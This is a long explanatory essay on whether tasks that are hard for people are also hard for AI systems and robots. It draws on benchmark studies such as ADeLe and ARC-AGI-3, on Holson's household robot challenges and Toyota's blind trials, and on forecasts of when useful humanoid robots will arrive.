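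On most of the scales, models succeeded less often as the demands increased. This again goes against the popular version of the paradox, at least for written questions. But the levels don't measure human difficulty consistently, so people may find one level 4 question far easier than another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away could rate a 4 for understanding other minds. Most five-year-olds know that Sally will look in the wrong place. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs could also rate a 4, and many adults would need to work it out on paper.

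Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They scored each classifier much as Frey and Osborne had scored theirs, by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The average was 0.84 when the classifier had seen other questions from the same tasks, 0.81 when the tasks were new to it, and 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, but slightly worse on new ones (0.79). It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics chip, while the classifier took four seconds on a laptop.

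Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports a higher figure, about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on unfamiliar tasks. The closest number in the 2025 preprint is a score of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and that score isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. The score on new tasks was 0.85.

Even 0.75 is useful to a company deciding whether to trust a model with a new kind of question. It solves only part of a forecaster's problem, because the classifier predicts how an existing model will do on an unfamiliar task. To predict how the next model will do, a forecaster would first have to estimate its 18 abilities, which don't all improve together. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models mainly gained knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained more in logic and, to the researchers' surprise, in understanding other minds.

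The scales do explain why success at "reasoning" in one test is weak evidence about reasoning elsewhere. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. When the research appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) described this as resolving the argument over whether AI can reason. This finding resolves the disagreement that came from people using tests of different difficulty, but all the tests used questions with markable answers.

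### ARC-AGI and gaps built on purpose

Benchmark designers usually want tasks that current models do badly, because a test that every model passes can't show which is best. Kwa and colleagues point out that this biases comparisons with people. They cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators filtered the questions against the best language models of the time.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of tasks chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines. François Chollet published the first, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in 2019. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and it scores models partly on how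 few actions they need compared with people.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. Some news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had done the same, and says the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

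The low score on ARC-AGI-3 in March was very weak evidence about how long the gap between people and machines would last. The designers had set out to find games that people could solve and machines couldn't. If they succeeded, the first scores would be low whether the gap was going to last six months or thirty years. A supporter of the popular version of the paradox could have used the score as a new example, but the original version doesn't apply because the games involve almost no physical skill.

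With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected before the release that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

Gaps in benchmarks may close sooner than most. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on tasks like them. It also thinks researchers may choose fields where they expect progress soon. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, so it is a closed domain despite its unfamiliar games.

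Filtering out the questions that a model gets right can also exaggerate a gap. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer keeps only those it gets wrong, its score on the new benchmark is zero. If it tries those questions again, it will get about half of them right without having improved.

A gap that people have known about for years, such as laundry, is more likely to last than one found in a benchmark released last month. Suppose that new gaps appear at a steady rate, and that half close after one year and half after nine. At any time, 90% of the open gaps will be the nine-year kind, because they stay open nine times as long. Age is still an uncertain guide, since people were citing computer vision as a gap in 2011, shortly before it began to close.

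### Within a domain and between domains

The studies of software and written questions don't refute every version of Moravec's paradox. Tasks that are harder for people can also be harder for machines within every domain, while the paradox still holds between domains. The following invented figures show how.

| Task | Time for a person | Machine's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short software task | 10 minutes | 95% |
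| Medium software task | 1 hour | 80% |
| Long software task | 4 hours | 50% |
| Short household task | 1 minute | 40% |
| Medium household task | 5 minutes | 20% |
| Long household task | 20 minutes | 5% |

Within both the software tasks and the household tasks, the machine does worse on the ones that take people longer. But across all six tasks, the correlation between the logarithm of human time and the machine's success is about +0.2, because the household tasks are quicker for people and harder for the machine. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

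Human difficulty then predicts machine difficulty well within each kind of task but not between the two kinds, as the forum reader's scales implied. Kwa and colleagues provide good evidence that it does so within software. METR's comparison of domains shows that the prediction can fail between them, but the comparison used a handful of benchmarks chosen because the data were available, so it can't establish the correlation between domains.

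These studies also contain too few physical tasks to test the claim people most often associate with Moravec. None of Kwa and colleagues' 170 tasks is physical. ADeLe uses only text, and most of its benchmarks demand no spatial reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a screen. METR's comparison includes Tesla's cars and a simulated robot arm, but it couldn't test whether tasks that are harder for people are also harder for either machine. As METR notes, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks barely cover the main skills of either. To compare nursing with programming, researchers would have to time nurses changing dressings and helping patients out of bed, then have a robot attempt the same tasks.

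## Robot demonstrations and robot tests, by who chose the tasks

Until somebody runs a comparison of that kind, forecasters have to judge robots from videos, contests and laboratory trials. Robots look much less capable when someone other than the company that built them chooses the tasks. The tests also differ in other ways, such as how long the tasks take, so the choice of task can't explain the whole difference.

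### Tasks chosen by the robot's maker

A company that films its own robot chooses the task, arranges the room and decides which attempt to publish. The newsletter Second Thoughts warns that viewers may be watching the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene that avoids whatever the robot can't handle. The company can also speed up the video. At eight times the real speed, a robot that takes four minutes to fold a shirt appears to take half a minute.

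Repeated attempts alone can hide a very high failure rate. A robot that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This matters most for long tasks. In January 2026 the Californian company Figure AI showed one of its humanoid robots working at a dishwasher for four minutes. According to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the robot carried out 61 actions without help. If it got each action right 99% of the time, it would finish all 61 on 54% of attempts. If it got each one right 95% of the time, it would finish on only 4%. Figure would then need about 23 attempts to get one good video, which would look the same to a viewer as a video of the more reliable robot. Cuts make a good video even easier to get, because the company can film each stage until it works.

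Teleoperation is harder to spot, since a person can steer a robot through a task in a single take at normal speed. It can even mislead people in the room, as it probably did when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at the Cybercab launch in October 2024. According to Understanding AI, Elon Musk told the guests that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would walk among them. That was accurate, but Optimus almost certainly could not have tended a bar by itself.

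Contests can have the same problem. RoboticsTomorrow's *Galbot Clinches Gold Medal at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025), a press release from the Chinese company Galbot, says that most of the 22 teams in a skills contest in Beijing relied on remote control. Galbot had an interest in pointing this out, because its own robot worked autonomously and won at sorting medicines. In May 2026 a reporter from Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot do similar work in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from the shelf to a chute, and Galbot had to retrain it whenever the warehouse stocked a new item. Galbot said that its newer installations were twice as fast. Someone who had read only about the medal would probably have expected a faster, more adaptable robot.

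Customers also influence what the public sees robots do. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. This figure doesn't establish the newspaper's claim that performing is in effect the only job these robots do at any scale, because it combines performing with two other uses and leaves up to 40% of shipments for everything else. But most of these customers didn't need a robot that could do a useful job reliably. A theatre can buy one that repeats a routine on a flat stage but would fall over at a kerb. People who see many dancing robots and few working ones may overestimate how agile robots are in general and learn little about how useful they are.

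A long live broadcast avoids several of these problems. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* describes one that Figure made in May 2026. Scott Walter, who assesses companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, had written that humanoid robots would be of limited use until they could work an eight-hour shift at a human pace. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, replied that his robots already did this every day, and Figure started the broadcast about a day later.

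The robots found the barcode on each package and put the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. They handled 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds, while an average person needs about three seconds. Viewers also saw a robot let a box through the wrong way up, which an edited video would probably have left out. Figure kept going after the eight hours, and Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports the company's claim that three robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in just over 24 hours with nobody steering them. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* points out that these results come from Figure's own stream, not an independent test.

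Although Walter chose the length of the shift, Figure chose the work. According to Money.bg, some viewers noticed that the robots were doing the same job as in an hour-long video from almost a year earlier. Adcock could accept the challenge at a day's notice because he already knew how his robots performed at that job. The stream is therefore good evidence that the robots could keep working, but almost no evidence that they could do a different job.

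Figure then had an intern called Aime compete against the robots for ten hours. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. Aime averaged 2.79 seconds per package and the robots 2.83.

These averages make the robots look closer to human speed than they were. ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) says that Aime took the meal and rest breaks that California law requires, and that he fell behind around the fifth hour, after going to the bathroom. His average of 2.79 seconds is ten hours divided by the number of packages he sorted, so it includes those breaks. If the breaks totaled an hour, he sorted a package every 2.5 seconds while he was at the belt.

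For an employer, though, the robots' stamina might matter more than Aime's speed. He finished with blisters and said his left forearm felt broken, while the robots kept working. At 2.83 seconds per package, they would sort about 30,500 packages in 24 hours. The employer would also need to know what the robots cost and how many packages ended up the wrong way round, which the contest totals don't include.

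### Holson's fifteen household tasks

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who used to work at Google X, wanted to see robots do chores that their makers hadn't chosen. The kickboxing at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, had disappointed him. That September, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he challenged robotics companies to get their robots to do 15 household tasks, and he filmed himself doing them.

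Holson had noticed that the laundry tasks in popular robot videos suited the existing technology. Engineers typically trained a robot on hundreds of recordings of a person steering it through a task of 10 to 30 seconds. The person couldn't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, and could do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. The robot's hands had no sense of touch, and it could place things only to within about one to three centimetres. These limits don't matter much for folding a towel, so Holson looked for tasks where he thought they would matter, or where the robot would get wet.

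| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through |
| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a man's dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
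| Basic tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick out the right key on a keyring and turn it in a lock |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wet a sponge and wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash grease off a pan in a sink |

Entrants had to submit an uncut video at normal speed, and the robot had to work autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson. A machine built specially for peeling oranges didn't qualify. Entrants could still make repeated attempts, because one success was enough for a medal.

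On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after Holson's post, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done most of the tasks. The company had fine-tuned its robot foundation model on recordings of each task, using under nine hours of data for most of them. Understanding AI reports that the company used 176 successful examples for the sock task.

In an account reprinted by Robots and Startups, Holson concedes that he was wrong to think a robot would need force feedback to spread peanut butter, many-fingered hands to use a key and waterproofing to wash up. Physical Intelligence's robots did these tasks with cameras and pincers. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* quotes his explanation that a camera close to the fingers shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, so the model can infer the forces. A human hand has about 17,000 touch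 sensors, according to Second Thoughts, and these robots had none.

An expert had picked tasks because he thought robot hands weren't good enough for them, but the company's robot did ten of them with a few hours of recordings for each. This is some evidence that physical work is hard for robots because data is scarce, rather than because their hands are poor. Poor hands still mattered for other tasks. The robot couldn't hang up a dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

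Understanding AI counts 10 tasks completed by Physical Intelligence, and Scientific American counts 11. The extra one is probably the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool, although the company accepts that this broke the rules. The other ten are the gold-medal door, the T-shirt, the sock, the dog bag, all three tool tasks and all three wet ones. IHMC Robotics had already won the bronze medal for doors in October with a time of 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled the matched socks. The dress shirt, the orange and the self-closing push door remained unsolved. Holson also kept open a stricter version of the key task, in which the robot receives the keys in one hand and can't use the other. Physical Intelligence's robot had picked the keys up from a table.

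A robot that can pull a self-closing door open and get through before it shuts could almost certainly push one open. Pushing a door open was probably missing from the list of solved tasks because nobody had bothered to film it. Anyone who forecasts from a list of unsolved tasks may therefore be including tasks that robots can already do.

### How good the robots were

Physical Intelligence published success rates as well as videos. On average, its robots completed a task 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through it. If a completed task counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts averaged about 42%. Models fine-tuned on the same tasks without the earlier robot training never succeeded, and averaged 9% progress. The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rates.

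A robot that fails about half the time would impress someone who saw only the successful videos, but that failure rate would be a serious problem in a household. If the robot had to make a sandwich, clean its hand and wipe the counter, with a 52% chance of success at each, it would complete all three only 14% of the time.

The robots also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. The top of that range partly reflects Holson's rules, because he didn't accept anything slower than ten times his own time.

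It is less clear how far the results beat expectations. In January 2026 Holson wrote that companies had finished nearly all the tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected. But he told Scientific American that he had meant some bronze tasks to take a month or two, the silver and gold ones to follow in the next six months, and only the most difficult to take a year or a year and a half. By that timetable, many of the successes were only a few months early. Scientific American also wrote that he expected the challenges to take years. That best fits the dress shirt task, which he put 3 to 10 years away in his original post and which was one of the three that nobody had done.

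A reader of Holson's newsletter, General Robots, made a more serious objection. He argued that enough good demonstrations can overfit a model to most tasks, so that it learns the examples too closely and fails when anything changes. Lists of tasks may then be a poor way to measure a general-purpose robot. Holson largely agrees that overfitting is a danger. He told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task that took eight hours of recordings would need 800 hours after two such steps.

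The list is still somewhat useful despite the objection. Physical Intelligence didn't know the tasks when it collected the data for its general model, and it still needed only a few hours for each. This is evidence that engineers can now teach robots new chores fairly quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot already trained on a chore can do it in someone else's kitchen.

Some of the tasks were also less new than they appeared. Physical Intelligence says no earlier robotic system had demonstrated them, but another reader thought an old Boston Dynamics video already met the standard for the gold-medal door. Holson had once programmed a robot to get through such a door, though it took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop. The advance was that the robots learned from examples, which let the company use the same approach for doors and sandwiches.

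GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April the Chinese company Xingdong Era beat Physical Intelligence at the key, sock and orange tasks, with its robot peeling the orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives its time for the key as 49 seconds, against 66 for Physical Intelligence. Holson had said he would recognise challengers at least 25% faster than the current winner, and this time is 26% faster. The figures appear to be the company's own. If they are right, the orange task took about seven months to solve instead of three and a half.

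### The harder list and the robot games

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. He wanted some to require fast movement, which none of the first tasks did. After complaints that the robots had waved their sponges around without cleaning much, he also required them to leave no ketchup on the counter.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away | Fry an egg sunny side up and put it on a plate | Separate the yolk from the white with the shell |
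| More tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill with a sponge | Hammer in a nail until it is flush with the wood | Wind up a yo-yo and throw it once |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal, sort and lay down a poker hand without showing it |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish and pull the bin to the kerb | Get into a car and fasten the seat belt |

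Holson picked some of these tasks by considering what people find difficult. He asked his wife, a preschool teacher, which fine movements children need help with, and she suggested opening snacks. He included the yolk partly because many people find it challenging, and says he can slide a fried egg out of the pan unbroken only two times out of three. Someone who trusted the popular version of Moravec's paradox would instead look for tasks that people find easy when trying to find ones that robots can't do.

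His first list gives him some support, because it fits the idea that household tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for machines. Understanding AI suggests that the orange was perhaps the hardest of those tasks for a person, and it was among the last three left unclaimed. With so few tasks, that could be a coincidence.

More than seven months after the second list appeared, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks, and none of the post titles that Physical Intelligence had listed by mid-October 2026 mentions them. Companies had completed 12 of the 15 tasks on the first list in less than four months. This difference may not mean that progress slowed sharply, because Holson wrote the second list after seeing what the robots could do and left out the kind of task that had turned out to be easy. Companies may also have had less reason to compete once Physical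 Intelligence had won most of the medals. Its 2026 posts are mainly about longer memory for robots, precise movement and more general models.

In May 2026 Figure released a video that came close to Holson's bed-making task, showing two humanoid robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes how they opened doors, hung up clothes, took out rubbish and made the bed together, each using its own cameras to judge what the other was about to do. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* (2026) calls the bed-making the most notable part. But Holson's task requires top and bottom sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, and Figure mentions its robots handling only the comforter. A company that chooses its own version of a task can leave out the awkward parts and still describe accurately what its robots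 did.

Holson also had to drop his rule that videos be shown at normal speed, joking that getting robot companies to post them was impossible. Entrants still had to send uncut footage, but the public was no longer guaranteed to see how slow a robot was.

Both lists contain only short tasks. Holson called frying the egg a "very long horizon task" and taking out the rubbish another long one, but Understanding AI says neither took a person more than five minutes. Assembling a bed or painting a room takes hours, and a robot has to remember what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's model could remember up to about 15 minutes of events by summarising earlier ones in text.

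At live events where the organisers set the tasks, a company can't publish only its best attempt. More than 2,000 robots took part in the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. Half of the 50 events were versions of human sports, and the others included sorting books, laying bricks, gardening and picking up beans with tweezers. In *Beyond Spectacle*, Roberts considers the practical events the better test of how useful the robots are. The robots struggled when a cable lay at the wrong angle or a package moved unexpectedly, and recovering from such errors was the hardest part.

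Even so, most people see these games through short clips. Roberts says that social media filled up with videos of robots sprinting and jumping, although half of the events had nothing to do with sport. The organisers can choose a balanced set of tasks, but they can't control whether people share videos of the non-sporting ones, such as picking up beans.

### Chores that people want robots to do

Holson's tasks were still one roboticist's idea of what would be difficult and useful. For their benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K, researchers at Stanford University instead compiled about 2,000 everyday activities, largely from surveys of how people spend their time, and asked more than 1,400 people how much they would like a robot to do each one. People were keen to hand over laborious cleaning, but much less keen on handing over games. The researchers built the benchmark mainly from the highest-rated activities.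 Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes the result as 1,000 household tasks "grounded in real human needs".

BEHAVIOR's researchers chose tasks by asking people to rate how much they wanted a robot's help with each one. This reduces the influence of what roboticists find interesting or easy to show. It doesn't produce a fair sample of physical work, because the ratings don't measure how often anyone does each task. Nursing tasks, for example, are almost entirely missing. The researchers also had to be able to simulate every task, since BEHAVIOR's robots work in virtual homes.

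For the 2025 challenge, the organisers selected 50 of the tasks, which ranged from making toast to tidying a room (Stanford HAI, *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, 2025). They gave entrants 10,000 demonstrations, recorded by people steering the simulated robot for about 1,200 hours in total. Scoring allowed partial credit, so a robot that got three of four required objects into the right places earned 75% for that attempt.

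The winning BEHAVIOR team scored about 26%. That score includes partial credit, so the team completed no more than 26% of its attempts, and probably far fewer. The most comparable figure for Physical Intelligence's robots on Holson's list is their average progress of 72%. The BEHAVIOR winners started from one of Physical Intelligence's earlier models and had an average of 24 hours of demonstrations per task, while the company had nine hours or less.

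The gap has other causes besides who chose the tasks. Many of BEHAVIOR's tasks involve moving between rooms and handling several objects over several minutes, whereas some of Holson's need only two arms at a table. Physical Intelligence could leave out tasks that its grippers couldn't do, but a BEHAVIOR entrant got zero for any task it skipped. The two scores also measure progress differently, and a simulated robot can fail because the simulation is poor. Still, a forecaster estimating how soon robots will take over the chores people dislike should give the 26% more weight than a video of a robot doing one of those chores.

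### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

A robot test can have a fair list of tasks and an honest success rate and still not show why the robot succeeded. A researcher who knows which model is controlling the robot may lay out a shirt a little more neatly for her own. The lighting may change between morning and afternoon, and a worn gripper may drop things that a new one would hold. If she tests her own model in the morning and its rival later, the effects of these differences can be mistaken for an advantage of her model.

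The Toyota Research Institute tried to rule out selection bias in its 2025 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. "Large behaviour model" is Toyota's name for a robot foundation model that learns many manipulation tasks. The institute trained its models on about 1,700 hours of robot data, then fine-tuned them on new tasks such as slicing an apple and fitting a brake disc to a bicycle wheel. It compared them with models trained only on the task being tested.

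In the tests on real robots, a computer chose at random which model would go next, and the people running the trials didn't know which one it was. They matched the objects' starting positions by laying a reference image over the live camera picture. Each model normally had 50 attempts at a task. The institute ran about 1,800 attempts on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

Robotics researchers often use far fewer attempts, so they can easily pick the worse model. Suppose two models have true success rates of 60% and 50%. With ten attempts each, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. With 50 attempts each, this falls to about 18%. The Toyota team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

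Toyota's trials supported training on many tasks, but showed a more modest benefit than Physical Intelligence's contrast between 52% and zero. After fine-tuning, the large models generally did better than the single-task ones and needed roughly a third to a fifth as many examples to reach similar performance on a new task. Without fine-tuning, their results were mixed. Toyota's single-task models could learn many of the tasks, while Physical Intelligence's comparison model completed none. This may be because the two laboratories used different tasks and compared their models with different alternatives. Physical Intelligence's gap is unlikely to be noise, given its size, but it depends heavily on how good the comparison model was.

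Toyota also tested the models in conditions that differed from those in the recordings. All the models did worse, though the fine-tuned large ones generally did better than the others. Varied training seems to reduce the problem Holson worried about, such as a different table or a different sock, but not remove it.

Toyota's researchers chose the tasks, so we can't infer from their success rates how robots would do on the chores people most want done. The institute also makes the models it tested, although the blind trials gave it little chance to favour them. Its result is more useful for predicting how many demonstrations a task will need than for predicting which chore robots will learn next, because a company still has to choose which tasks to record. If a task takes 200 demonstrations without prior training and a large model cuts that to between 40 and 67, a company can teach its robots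 about three to five times as many tasks with the same number of demonstrations.

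## Forecasts of useful robots made in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, people who had seen much the same robots disagreed about whether useful ones were months or decades away. Many of them sold robots or robot parts, and few said exactly what a robot would have to do to prove them right.

### Forecasts of a few years

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave the earliest date. When asked at the CES trade show in January 2026 how long humanoid robots would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year," according to Jacobs. He mainly cited progress in whole-body movement. His answer is hard to take literally, because he admitted in the same session that robots still lacked good hands and a sense of touch. Nvidia sells the chips and simulation tools that many robots depend on, so it gains from optimism about them.

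He also didn't say which abilities he meant. He was right if he meant running, since a robot beat the human record for the half-marathon in April, but almost certainly wrong if he meant housework. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, from late November, describes robots that "still struggle to fold a bedsheet".

By late 2025 Elon Musk was predicting that Tesla could make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year by 2030. Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, reports that Musk and Huang both pointed to huge investment in data centres and to shrinking workforces in ageing societies. These are reasons to expect money and demand, but they are not tasks that robots have done. FEV Consulting, which advises robot manufacturers, forecast that about one million humanoids would be at work worldwide by 2035, roughly the number Musk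 said Tesla alone could make in a single year by 2030.

Tesla's production figures will show whether Musk's forecast was right, but not whether the robots are useful, since a company could sell a million robots mostly for entertainment such as dancing. Musk also says that such machines will bring an age of "amazing abundance", but he gives no date, and nobody could score the claim.

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, made a more specific forecast in autumn 2026. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. According to the Hindustan Times, he reasons that language models can already plan, so a robot will be able to chain dexterous acts into complex tasks as soon as it can perform a series of them reliably. He is extrapolating from what language models have done on computers, and his forecast depends on the specialist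 models that drive robots improving as quickly as language models did.

Others in the industry also divide the work this way. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should build skills for tasks lasting five to ten minutes and that general-purpose AI companies would solve long-term planning. The newsletter doubts that skills and planning separate so cleanly, because people often learn something during a small job that changes the whole plan. A robot that strips the thread of a screw while building another robot like itself has to detect the damage by touch or sight, then work out which later steps still make sense.

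Gajewski's forecast also needs tighter wording before anyone can score it. Factory robots have helped build other robots for decades, with every part arriving in a fixed position. A fair test would start with loose parts and allow no teleoperation.

### Forecasts of many years

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who complained that people infer general competence from single feats, is much more pessimistic. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies training robots on videos of human hands were leaving out touch, which people depend on to handle things. In the January 2026 edition of his annual scorecard of his own predictions, he predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

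How this prediction is scored will depend on what counts as dexterity. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best robot hands already match or surpass human ones. But the article also quotes Ludovic Righetti of New York University, who says they can't match human hands for sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Physical Intelligence's robots managed a key and a butter knife with cameras alone, which is some evidence against Brooks's emphasis on touch. They failed about half the time across all their tasks, though.

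Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more weight on the shortage of data. In 2025 he called it a 100,000-year gap, because one person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* says that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take about 76,000 years, so Goldberg's figure is about the right size.

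If robots needed 100,000 years of recordings, 10,000 robots working around the clock would take ten years to make them. A million robots would take about five weeks. The shortage could therefore last for years and then end quickly, if customers would pay for a million robots that were not yet very good. But a model may learn different amounts from an hour of reading and an hour of wiping counters. The Toyota Research Institute saw benefits from only 1,700 hours. According to Jacobs, Dominik Boemer of FEV said there was no clear benchmark for how much training a robot would need to go from folding shirts to doing several chores.

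In the 2026 Nautilus interview *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg discusses a debate at a robotics conference in China about whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Most of the audience voted no before the debate, and even more voted no afterwards. The interviewer gives the figures as 80% of 3,000 people.

The question combined ability with cost and demand. One panellist argued that humanoids would cost more than the people they replaced, and another that cars and computers had left American unemployment roughly unchanged. An engineer could accept either argument, vote no and still expect robots to be able to do most jobs. The interviewer also asked whether the audience shared a blind spot, since roboticists' careers suffer if hype leads to a backlash. Goldberg thought not, because these people work with robots and know their limits. That is a better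 reason to trust them about robots in 2026 than about robots in 2050. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines that aren't humanoid.

In September 2026, a writer in Understanding AI with no such commercial interest predicted that overcoming all the obstacles to useful humanoids would take "many years — maybe even decades". Most of the obstacles are things robots can't yet do, such as handling unfamiliar objects and working on one job for hours, but price and safety are obstacles too. He later wrote in Understanding Robots' *Let’s learn about robots together* that driverless cars took 15 years to get from promising demonstrations to medium-scale use, and that he wouldn't be surprised if robots took as long.

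However, people may buy a robot before it has overcome every obstacle. A family might not mind if a robot took two hours to load the dishwasher while they slept. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish translation of the Economist article, cites experts who expect the first million humanoids in American homes within 5 to 15 years. That could happen even if Understanding AI is right.

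| Forecast | When anyone can check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: human-level ability "this year" | End of 2026 | No humanoid can do a range of ordinary jobs as well as an average worker |
| Gajewski: a robot that assembles its siblings | Autumn 2028 | No robot has built a working copy from loose parts without help |
| Musk: a million Optimus robots a year | End of 2030 | Tesla makes fewer |
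| Brooks: dexterity far below human hands | After 2036 | Before then, robots on sale handle unfamiliar objects about as well as people |
| Debate audience: most workers not replaced | 2050 | Humanoids have replaced most workers |
| Understanding AI: many years, maybe decades | No fixed date | Within two or three years, affordable robots work safely for hours in unfamiliar homes |

The optimists' deadlines come before Brooks's and Goldberg's, so unless progress is very fast, someone looking back in 2031 will find failed forecasts only among the optimists, even if Brooks and Goldberg later turn out to be just as wrong.

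### From language models to robots

The newest argument for expecting useful robots soon is that language models have started to control them. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software moved the robot. A year later, Google further trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could produce the gripper's movements itself. Many robot foundation models now work this way.

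Progress in language models didn't automatically improve these robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* explains that robotics laboratories mostly build on small language models and their own data. The small models already understand spoken commands and recognise objects well enough, so replacing them with more capable ones doesn't remove a bottleneck. Until 2026, a better chatbot was therefore weak evidence that better robots were coming, although the essay suggests that a sufficiently capable model might improve robots.

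GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made that suggestion look more plausible. In the best-known demonstration, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the results were very good after five iterations. The article also reports that in a test by the evaluation company Robocurve, Astra succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Robocurve has a stake in such tests, since it says in its profile at the investor Y Combinator that whoever builds the trusted measure of robots becomes the reference for everyone.

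But Astra was much worse at precise work. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20 attempts. It also stopped for seconds at a time to process, which made it too slow for most robot work.

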